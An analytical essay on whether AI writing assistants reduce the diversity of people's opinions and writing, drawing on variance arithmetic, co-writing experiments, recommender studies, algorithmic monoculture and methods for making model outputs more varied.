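Suppose that an assistant favours position a on some issue, and that using it moves each person a fraction w of the way there. Someone who started with opinion x then has

new opinion = (1 − w)x + wa.

Everyone moves towards the same point, a, so a cancels out when one person's new opinion is subtracted from another's. The new gap between them is 1 − w times the old one. Variance depends on squared gaps, so it becomes (1 − w)² times what it was. If w is 0.1, every gap shrinks by 10% and the variance by 19%, whatever position the assistant favours.

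The table applies this to an imaginary population, half with an opinion of 30 on a 100-point scale and half with 70. The average is 50 and the variance is 400. In every row except the third, w is 0.1.

| What happens | New opinions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses an assistant at 50 | 32 and 68 | 50 | 324 |
| Everyone uses an assistant at 90 | 36 and 72 | 54 | 324 |
| Everyone moves up by 4 points | 34 and 74 | 54 | 400 |
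| The assistant mirrors each user | 30 and 70 | 50 | 400 |
| People choose whichever of two assistants, at 10 and 90, is closer to their view | 28 and 72 | 50 | 484 |
| People use one of those two assistants at random | 28, 36, 64 and 72 | 50 | 340 |

An assistant whose position is 50 makes people's opinions more alike without changing the average, so a study that tested only for persuasion would miss its effect. Shifting everyone's opinion by 4 points changes the average but leaves the differences between people the same.

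An assistant that mirrors each user's opinion leaves the variance of opinions unchanged. Real assistants mirror users to some extent. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science* that found 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. If agreement also makes people more extreme, the gaps between their opinions will grow, as they do when people choose whichever of two assistants is closer to their own view.

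Having several assistants does not guarantee variety. If people use them at random,

new variance = (1 − w)² × variance of opinions + w² × variance of the assistants' positions.

With w at 0.1, only a hundredth of the variance in the assistants' positions carries over to people's opinions. To offset the 19% loss, the assistants' positions would need 19 times the variance of people's opinions, which is impossible on this scale. Random use of different assistants can still create disagreement where there was none. If everyone started at 50, assistants at 10 and 90 would move some people to 46 and others to 54. But different companies' models often give similar answers, so their positions may be much closer together than 10 and 90.

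The difference between persuasion and convergence also applies to yes-or-no judgments. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed. Suppose 60 out of 100 people first answer "sad". If the AI also answers "sad", about 13 of the other 40 switch, and the chance that two random people agree rises from 52% to 61%. If the AI answers "happy", about 20 of the 60 switch and the majority reverses, but the chance of agreement stays at 52%.

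### Experiments with opinionated assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to generate either arguments that social media is good or arguments that it is bad.

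People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the other direction with the critical one. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model, so most did not simply accept its suggestions.

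The researchers tested for differences in average opinion, not in spread, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the spread. If no is scored as −1, undecided as 0 and yes as 1, the control group, where 33% answered no and 35% yes, has a variance of 0.68. The size of the shift implies that about 25% of the people with the favourable assistant still answered no, which gives a variance of 0.66. By this estimate, the average moved clearly but the spread barely changed.

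The simple model predicts a fall of about a third for a shift of this size. But a question with three possible answers can't record a move of a fifth of the way towards yes, so the survey may have missed some convergence.

The model also assumes that everyone moves by the same fraction. Jakesch and colleagues found that people whose views conflicted with the assistant's accepted fewer of its suggestions. If their opinions also moved less, a single assistant could push people apart. Suppose the assistant in the imaginary population is at 90 and only the people at 70 respond. They move to 72, the others stay at 30, and the variance rises from 400 to 441. The experiment could not test this properly, because participants reported their earlier opinions only after the writing task, and the assistant had already affected those answers.

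Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 suggestions favouring standardized testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with a control group. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

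The other experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the side GPT-4's suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Dolan reports average shifts but no figures for spread, and a half-point shift in the average could come with very different changes in spread. Suppose the control group's average is 3 and the assistant's position is 5. The variance falls by 44% if everyone moves a quarter of the way towards 5, but doesn't change if everyone moves up by half a point.

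Measuring opinions before the task could help distinguish these cases. If researchers plot each person's later opinion against their earlier one, the model predicts a line with a slope of 1 − w, while a uniform shift would leave the slope at 1. Random variation in how people answer surveys also flattens the line, so researchers should compare the slope with the control group's.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns about persuasion rather than convergence, saying that if many people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

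These experiments probably overstate how much ordinary assistants shift opinions, because the researchers deliberately gave theirs a strong slant. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic on which few people had entrenched views. Changes to social media feeds rarely moved opinions on long-running political disputes. The assistant experiments measured only short-term effects, so they can't show whether people return to their earlier views or shift further with repeated use.

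*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one way an assistant could influence people's arguments. With AI suggestions on the screen, writers spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more effort judging and developing the AI's. If many people start from similar suggestions, their arguments could become more alike even if their conclusions do not. But the study examined how people write, so it does not estimate persuasion or convergence.

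### Changed text or changed minds

Ordinary assistants can also change which position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, with no instruction to argue for either side. About half of the 55 used it little or only for advice and information, while the rest had it write much of their essay.

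The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the control group. For example, an increase of that size would raise the share from 40% to about 68%. If the remaining essays split evenly between yes and no, the variance of positions across all essays would then fall by almost half, and the average would not change.

The experiment does not show that the assistant caused all of this. People chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The group of heavy users was also small, about 27 people, and GPT-4o classified the essays as neutral or not.

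A neutral essay is also weak evidence of a neutral opinion. The researchers asked only an open question about how well the essay reflected the writer's views and style, and did not ask participants for their own answer to the essay question before and after writing. Heavy users were much less likely than the control group to feel that their essays were in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them. Some may have submitted a balanced essay while still believing that money brings happiness.

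Another part of the study shows that text can change without anyone changing their mind. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, without the students taking part. The models moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions had been smaller and more varied. Even when asked only to correct grammar, a model sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready for them. The revised version said that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

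*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread in readers' impressions of writers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's version but did so only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

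About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had produced some of them. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of how confident writers seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% fall in variance. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points on a 100-point scale, while those who had already seemed confident gained about 3. This resembles the simple model, in which people furthest from the assistant's position move the most.

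Political positions may not have followed the same pattern. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme when they used AI. If this happened on both sides of an issue, readers would have thought people disagreed more, even as the writers came to seem equally confident.

AI made essays more neutral in one study and opinions more extreme in the other, possibly because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, whereas people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without stating a view. An assistant might exaggerate a position it has been given and write a balanced answer when it has not been given one. To test this, researchers would need to give the same model the same people's requests with and without their opinions.

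AI-assisted text can affect readers' opinions even if writers keep their own. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. This is also an average effect, so it doesn't measure whether opinions converged. They might converge if all readers saw the same argument, but might not if readers saw stronger arguments from opposing sides.

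### Feedback loops in the long run

Small effects could add up if models learn from text that earlier models influenced. Suppose developers retrain an assistant after each round of use so that its position is always the average of its users' opinions. If each user moves a tenth of the way toward that position in each round (w = 0.1), only 12% of the original variance in opinions would remain after ten rounds.

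That result assumes that nothing else creates disagreement, but people also have new experiences, meet other people and read the news. If these influences added 40 to the variance each round in the population with a variance of 400, the variance would settle at about 211 instead of falling to zero. If they added 76, it would stay at 400. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how quickly new disagreement appears, as well as on how strongly assistants influence people.

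Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* models a different loop, which starts with the cost of learning. People can draw on the full range of knowledge, or they can pay less to use an AI that leaves out rare ideas. What they learn then shapes public knowledge. With the model's default settings, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth when AI-generated content was discounted by 20% than when it was not discounted. *What and Whose Knowledge?* summarizes Peterson's term "knowledge collapse" as the shrinking of knowledge to an increasingly narrow set of ideas.

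The result depends on AI omitting rare ideas and on people underestimating their value. In the model, people who recognize that value can pay to look for these ideas, which limits the collapse. An assistant that made obscure sources easier to find could instead widen the range of public knowledge. The model describes that range and does not directly predict whether people will agree, since they could still disagree strongly about the ideas that remain.

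In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. Abdulhai and colleagues call the result a cultural "lock-in", in which models' outputs reinforce the models' earlier assumptions. The loop can lock in false beliefs only if people trust the models, the models learn from people's responses, and there is too little outside evidence to correct either.

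Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations where language models played the users, and on records of real conversations with GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. The timing fits their hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a service and what they use it for. Conversations are also an imperfect record of beliefs, because someone who stops asking about religion may be just as religious as before.

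Having more models that differ from one another could weaken such loops, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues. But differences between models would not by themselves keep people's opinions different, as the example of randomly used assistants shows.

The idea of a loop reached the technology press in October 2026, when an article by Cawley (2026), *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, carried a headline warning that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. The article appears to be based on *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which the University of Copenhagen had publicized a week earlier in a press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

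The study measured how varied models' answers are. It put 200 prompts on each of 155 topics to 27 models, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. It measured variety with the exponential of entropy. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, scored at least 18.7% lower than Google's search results. If the search results were as varied as 100 equally common claims, GPT-5's answers would be as varied as at most about 81.

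The study did not measure what anyone believed or retrain models on their users' writing, so it did not test the cycle. It found that variety rose over time, which is not evidence of such a cycle, though other improvements could be masking one. The comparison with Google also used up to 40 web pages per topic, so the score suggests much more variety than someone who opens only two of them sees.

### What opinion surveys could show

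None of the studies above linked a population's survey answers to records of its assistant use. National surveys that repeat the same questions every year could show whether opinions have become less varied since 2022, but not why. A war, a recession or a popular policy can bring opinions together.

A single survey comparing users with non-users would not show whether assistants make opinions converge. If users are mostly young graduates, their opinions may have been more alike than non-users' before they started. Researchers would need each person's opinions from before they began using an assistant. They would also need to know which assistant each person used, since people whose assistants favor opposing views could move further apart.

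Like the proposed study of writing, a stronger design would start with people who rarely use assistants, but it would randomly divide them into three groups. The first would get no assistant, everyone in the second would get the same assistant, and the third would get several assistants with measurably different positions. After several months, the researchers would compare the variance and the average of each group's opinions. Another survey after access ended would show whether any convergence lasted.

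Everyone should answer the surveys without an assistant. The questions should use fine scales, such as 0 to 100, to record small changes in opinion, and should cover issues on which average opinion is near the middle. If most people already strongly agree with something, persuading the rest will reduce the variance partly because nobody can go above 100.

The study would have to be large. If opinions follow a bell curve, it would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% fall in variance. If w is 0.02, the variance falls by only 4%, and the study would need about 19,000 people in each group. Random errors in survey answers make the effect harder to detect. If they account for a quarter of the measured variance, a 19% fall in the variance of real opinions will reduce the measured variance by only 14%.

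Researchers should also measure how opinions on different issues are correlated. Suppose that half of people favour more immigration and half favour higher taxes. If the two opinions are unrelated, all four combinations of views are equally common. If the people who favour more immigration are the same people who favour higher taxes, only two combinations remain. The variance on each issue is the same in both cases, so measuring one issue at a time would not detect the loss of variety.

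## What the recommender results predict for assistants

The recommender experiments suggest six predictions about assistants. Each could prove false, and the evidence for them ranges from simple arithmetic to a single survey. Assistants differ from feeds in ways that strengthen some of the predictions and weaken others.

### Six predictions

| Prediction | Support from recommenders | Result that would refute it |
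|---|---|---|
| Variety among answers that are already good costs little satisfaction, while forced variety costs a lot | Moderate | People rate equally good alternatives clearly below the usual answer, or rate forced variety just as highly |
| Diversity scores improve more than users notice | Weak | In a blind test, users perceive a gain at least as large as the gain in the scores |
| Varied answers change what people use more than what they believe | Moderate | A month later, people's opinions have shifted as much, in standard deviations, as the positions in their assisted texts |
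| Variety inside each answer does not by itself make users differ from one another | Strong for what people see, untested for what they use | People who all get the same set of options produce more varied texts than people who each get one answer |
| Personalization makes users differ more from one another while narrowing each one | Moderate | After several months, users of a personalized assistant differ no more than users of a shared one, or each covers a wider range |
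| Effects fade when the intervention stops | Weak | Months later, people's unassisted work still differs from a control group's as much as it did during the intervention |

The prediction about satisfaction comes mainly from NU.nl and pass Culture. Clicks rose slightly when NU.nl removed redundant articles from a well-matched set, and fell by more than a third when pass Culture recommended items from much further down its ranking. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) offer a reason to expect this in *Algorithms vs. Peers*. For two weeks, they randomly gave 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat articles either picked by an algorithm or shared by their contacts. The odds of a click were about half as high if the user had not read about the topic in the previous month. This drop was slightly smaller for the algorithm's picks, presumably because the algorithm chose unfamiliar topics that suited the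 user.

More varied exposure does not always mean more varied use. On WeChat, articles from contacts were about 1.3% more likely than articles from the algorithm to cover an unfamiliar topic, but among the articles people clicked, those from the algorithm were about 2.8% more likely to cover one. The prediction that use will change more than belief rests partly on Levy's Facebook experiment, where people read more from the other political side but did not change their opinions on political issues.

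Readers at NU.nl did not rate the diversified lists as more varied, although the similarity score had fallen by about a third. Automatic scores for assistants can also fail to reflect what users notice. Besides embeddings, Jain and colleagues tested a score based on vocabulary, which had a correlation of 0.63 with people's judgments, and one based on file compression, which had a correlation of 0.28. Even a classifier that other researchers had built to detect meaningful differences reached only 0.60. A developer could therefore raise some of these scores considerably without users seeing much difference.

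The prediction about variety inside each answer follows from the entropy identity, as with the four readers who shared one list.

Spotify's podcast experiment is the main evidence for the prediction about personalization. Holtz and colleagues found the largest effects on the app's home screen, where the suggestions appeared. Among people who streamed from there, the entropy of each listener's podcast categories was 17.7% lower than in the control group, and the score for differences between listeners was 14.0% higher. For podcasts people found elsewhere in the app, entropy was only 3.3% lower and the differences between listeners did not measurably change. A personalized assistant might similarly make the texts people write with it differ more from one another, without changing how people write on their own.

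The Spotify test is also the main reason to expect effects to fade, since its effects shrank soon after it ended. But the extra logins at MovieLens lasted three months, and X users' opinions did not return to what they had been.

The most relevant evidence from assistants also points the other way. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week. About half had ChatGPT on the middle five days, and everyone worked without it on the first and last. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more novel and useful while they had access. They lost this advantage when access ended, but their ideas remained more alike. A month later, their ideas had an average embedding similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the control group. The two groups had started at 0.35 and 0.36.

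The study is small, and its follow-up used only one task, listing uses for a sponge. A significance test that counted every pair of students separately would also overstate the certainty of the result.

### One answer instead of a list

A poor recommendation in a feed does little harm because the user can choose something else. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically why this favours variety. It uses Steck's example of a viewer who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time, and assumes that the viewer will watch only one film from the list. The recommender cannot tell which films within a genre the viewer will enjoy most. Each extra romance is less likely to beat the best one already on the list, so at some point an action film adds more.

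Under their assumptions, a list of seven romances and three action films is worth about 15% more to this user than ten romances. But if there is room for only one film, a romance is the best choice, and picking the genre at random in the same proportions would make a match 17% less likely.

An assistant usually gives one answer, so forced variety should harm users more than it does in a feed. Users can ask again, which limits the harm.

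But an assistant can also give different answers to different people. Suppose users would rate the usual answer 8 out of 10 and four alternatives 7.8. Giving each user one of the five at random lowers the average rating by 2%, to 7.84, and reduces the chance that two users get the same answer from 100% to 20%. If users would rate the alternatives only 5, the average falls by 30%, to 5.6. The prediction about satisfaction still holds, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how good the alternatives are. The prediction about perception becomes stronger, because someone who asks once sees only one answer and can't tell what others received.

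The prediction about variety inside each answer is more likely to fail. It holds if people take in everything they see, as when everyone reads the same five views on a tax. But someone who asks for a metaphor will probably use only one. If everyone saw the same five metaphors, and 60% of people chose the first while 10% chose each of the others, two people would choose the same one 40% of the time, compared with roughly 72% when each user gets a single metaphor for time.

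People may not choose so differently in practice. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories became almost as similar when writers could ask for five ideas as when they could ask for one.

### Writing instead of choosing

A recommender chooses among texts by many authors, while an assistant writes the text itself. Even if a recommender sends everyone to the same ten articles, those may have ten different authors, and readers who discuss them will use their own words. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' answers were less varied than the source data for the same task, which leaves fewer good alternatives to draw on. Raising the temperature does not easily supply more, since research that Rios-Sialer cites found that it adds more incoherence than novelty. Increasing variety may therefore start to lower the quality of an assistant's answers sooner than it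 lowers the quality of recommendations from a large catalogue.

An assistant can also increase one kind of variety while reducing another. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about the Hakka language, warns that poor AI support can discourage people from using a minority language. Better support could still favour a few of the language's varieties, genres or cultural perspectives.

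Assistants' answers affect use more directly than recommendations do, because people send and publish what assistants write, and they may also affect beliefs more. Assistants that argued for one side moved average opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation after one writing task, while most changes to feeds barely moved opinions on political issues in weeks or months. This weakens the prediction that use will change more than belief, but an assistant that presented several sides might have less effect.

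The prediction that effects will fade is also weaker for assistants because people post the text assistants write. That text can stay online long after they have gone back to writing alone, and a later model may learn from it. One experiment would contribute only a tiny share of that model's training text, so this matters mainly for changes that reach most users.

### Questions with one right answer

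When only one answer is right, the prediction about satisfaction reverses, because even moderate variety gives some users a wrong answer. Personalization can adapt the explanation to what someone already knows, but it should not change the facts. Many other requests have more than one good answer. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a finding that practical guidance and writing make up more than half of ChatGPT messages, though practical guidance can still have one right answer, such as the safe dose of a medicine.

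Giving everyone the same answer helps only if that answer is correct. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. Three colleagues who consult it will all be wrong on those questions. If they used three assistants with the same error rate but independent errors, all three would be wrong on only 0.1% of questions, and most errors would show up as disagreements.

### Algorithmic monoculture

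Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many people or organizations rely on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied one possible harm, that every system fails the same people. For example, a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because all employers use similar software. To measure this overlap, the researchers divide the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The shared assistant in the example above has a ratio of 100.

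In tests on credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. In the credit data, both sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. The failures of image classifiers built on the same model overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch, and the overlap also depended on how the shared model was adapted. Two assistants with the same base model will therefore not necessarily make the same mistakes.

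*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the applicants or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. Suppose that only one of three applicants is suitable, and that a firm's own ranking puts that person first 60% of the time and the algorithm's ranking 70% of the time. Otherwise, the suitable applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring that person.

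| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their own rankings. Firms that share a ranking overlook the same applicants, so neither can find a good one whom the other has missed, as they could with separate rankings.

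The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Assistant users can each make sensible choices that together leave the group worse off. User ratings would not reveal this loss. If a test confirmed that moderate variety reduces satisfaction only slightly, researchers would still need to measure what the group gained from that variety.

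Competition may limit convergence where people are rewarded for originality. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) uses the example of Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player whose opponent uses ChatGPT therefore has a reason to use a different model, even a less accurate one. In Raghavan's mathematical model, stronger competition leads to more variety, though still less than would be best for the players as a group. In experiments with the game, switching language models changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. Novelists and advertisers face this kind of competition, but someone writing a complaint to a landlord does not.

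### Whether personalization prevents convergence

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, July 2026) models how people's writing style changes when they use an assistant repeatedly. Each writer has a preferred style and ends up a fraction λ of the way from it to the assistant's style, just as opinions moved by w in the earlier model. The paper compares three scenarios, and the results below assume that λ is the same for everyone.

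- **A shared assistant that never changes.** The gap between two authors shrinks to 1 − λ times the gap between their preferred styles.
- **A shared assistant that keeps learning from its users' writing.** The assistant's own style moves, but the gap between authors ends up the same as in the first scenario.
- **Personalized assistants.** Each learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. The gap becomes (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the original, where ρ is the weight on the assistant's own user.

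If λ is 0.5, a shared assistant halves the gap between two authors. A personalized assistant preserves 75% of the gap if ρ is two-thirds, and all of it if ρ is 1. Partial personalization therefore reduces the loss of variety but does not prevent it. When Thejaswi and colleagues write that personalization "does not prevent convergence", they mean that each author's style still settles into a stable state, but with a different assistant for each author.

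They also simulated 100 authors with different values of λ. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between authors started at about 0.175. It ended at 0.057 without personalization, 0.095 when ρ was two-thirds and 0.171 when ρ was 1. With personalization, the divergence fell below its final level before rising to it, because every assistant started from the same base model. A short trial of personalized assistants could therefore show convergence that would later partly reverse.

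In the model, users with personalized assistants differ more from each other than users who share one assistant, which supports half of the prediction about personalization. However, personalization can at most restore the differences users would have with no assistant. The paper does not examine whether each person's own writing becomes narrower.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform to a fixed shared assistant. Each writer weighs the benefit of a standard style (b), the harm of abandoning their own (c) and the value of standing out (θ). If b is 3 and c and θ are both 1, everyone moves two-thirds of the way toward the assistant's style, although moving halfway would be best for the group. Diversity, measured by squared differences in style, would be 2.25 times as high if everyone moved only halfway. Writers conform too much because they ignore how their conformity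 makes it harder for others to stand out. If nobody valued standing out, their individual choices would also be best for the group. The calculation assumes that writers' styles differ from the assistant's in unrelated ways. If two writers have similar styles, one of them can make the other more distinctive by conforming.

The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real writing, and the model covers style rather than ideas or opinions. It also assumes that preferred styles never change, and therefore that writers would return to them if they stopped using the assistant. If larger studies confirm what Liu and colleagues found, writers' preferences may drift towards the assistant's. Even full personalization might then fail to preserve people's original differences, because everyone's assistant would start from the same base.

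## Tests of more varied assistant answers

Developers can make an assistant's answers more varied by changing the prompt or the training, usually with a small loss in measured quality. But most tests scored answers that nobody used, and one of the most detailed tests found that much of the added variety was superficial. Only a few experiments checked whether people's own writing became more varied. None of the tests below followed users for weeks, so they cannot show whether people would stay satisfied.

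### Changing the prompt

Raising the temperature to get more varied answers can quickly damage quality. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and adjusting the temperature to fix this sharply reduced quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o was even less varied and gave 10,000 invented people only about 38 different occupations.

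Verbalized sampling adds variety without changing the temperature. Zhang and colleagues proposed it after tracing part of the loss of variety to judges' preference for typical text. The most typical answer to a request for a joke about coffee is one very familiar joke. Their prompt instead asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The most typical answer is then a list of different jokes, so even a model that strongly favours typical answers has to offer some variety.

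The table compares this prompt with a direct request and with a request for a plain list of five. The automatic score runs from 0 to 100 and rises as embeddings become less similar. People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people's ratings | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
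| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people's ratings | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people's ratings | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved most of the gain on both measures. For stories, it achieved about 60% of the gain in the automatic score but almost none of the gain that people perceived. An automatic score can therefore rise without people noticing a difference, as happened at NU.nl. The raters saw pairs of answers side by side, which most users don't.

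Zhang and colleagues measured quality with an AI judge, which gave poems scores between about 60 and 66. The basic version of their prompt lowered the score by about 3 points for larger models and 4 for smaller ones. When they also asked the model to reason first, variety increased further and the loss of quality almost disappeared.

Asking for probabilities may not always help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o scored 68.6% on coverage with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 68.1% with a similar prompt that did not ask for probabilities.

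Showing everyone the same list may not make users differ, as with the five metaphors earlier. A service could instead give each user one item from the list. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked for a US state offers California (25%), Alaska (17%), Maine (15%), Vermont (12%) and South Dakota (11%), among others. If a service drew one of these five for each user, in proportion to their probabilities, two users would get the same state about 22% of the time.

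A general request for variety doesn't specify what to vary. Jain and colleagues instead have the model classify the task, then add instructions for that type of task. For a story, the instructions ask for a different tone, genre or point of view. In one illustration, they plotted models' metaphors for time on a two-dimensional map of embeddings. With the added instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's metaphors covered 3.5 times as much area, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o covered 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. Jain and colleagues argue that variety and quality may appear to trade off because researchers measure both without considering the task.

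Prompts can also assign a perspective. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) had GPT-4o write 30 story plots as each of ten imaginary authors with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. Plots by different authors averaged 82.9 on a 100-point similarity scale, compared with 91.0 for plots from the single prompt that Doshi and Hauser had used. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling in a mixture of languages broadened the cultural knowledge and values in models' answers.

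Wan and Kalman then used these plots to repeat Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Stories by people who could request one plot were 0.5 points less similar to their group's average than stories by people without AI were to theirs. In the original experiment, they were 0.9 points more similar. The new experiment had only 97 writers, too few to show clearly that the plots increased variety, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments.

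The personas may not be the whole reason, because the plots also came from a newer model and no group in the new study received plots from the ordinary prompt. The analysis covered how varied the stories were, but not what readers thought of their quality.

### Changing the training

Training could make assistants give varied answers by default, without special prompts. A common form of preference training teaches the assistant to favour the highest-scoring of several answers over the lowest. Lanchantin and colleagues instead treat any answer close to the top score as good and any close to the bottom as bad, and train the assistant to favour the rarest good answer over the most common bad one.

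Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.7 counts as good. "Time is a river" scores 0.9 and appears in most answers, while "time is a tailor" scores 0.8 and appears once. This method would reinforce the tailor metaphor because it is both good and rare, whereas ordinary training would reinforce the higher-scoring river metaphor.

In the test with invented people, the researchers divided the number of different names by the number of valid answers, did the same for cities and occupations, and averaged the three results. The average was 54% with the best version of their method, 24% before training, and 9% after the equivalent ordinary training. Quality scores were almost the same in all three cases.

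The gain in variety was smaller for longer text. When models listed five words for a story with a given title, the method produced 75% more variety than ordinary preference training, and quality was 6% lower. An unmodified Llama then turned the words into one-paragraph stories. Sets of 16 stories contained 15% more distinct words than sets written from the word lists of ordinarily trained models, and their quality score was about 2% lower. A reward model gave these quality scores, so they may not match readers' judgments.

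Two methods from autumn 2026 are designed to let users or developers control variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond to explicit markers for different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) reports that its controllable method preserved variety during later training on mathematics and programming. A service could use such controls to give users who send the same prompt different kinds of answer.

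Developers could also collect preferences from more populations, but this works only if the answers people compare differ enough to reveal their disagreements. One solution that Jain and colleagues describe, from a dataset called Community Alignment, is to prompt a model for several answers that represent "diverse values".

Even then, averaging everyone's ratings can discard the variety. Suppose 60% of people rate answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% do the reverse. The average rating is 0.74 for A and 0.66 for B. If the model starts with a 50% chance of giving each answer, the earlier formula for preference training raises A's chance to 69% when β, the penalty for changing the model, is 0.1. When β is 0.02, A's chance rises to 98%, although 40% of people prefer B. Preserving both answers would require training that keeps track of who prefers which answer.

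### Variety in teaching materials

School materials are a good test of whether added variety matters, because education researchers have ways to classify tasks by what students must do. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated materials with 1,477 mathematics problems from a US curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on students' essays. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and excluded problems and comments that failed basic quality checks.

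With ordinary prompts, the models' materials were more similar to one another than the human ones were, by 78% in wording (measured by Self-BLEU) and 51% in embeddings. These figures average the results for both kinds of material, with and without details such as names, numbers and quotations.

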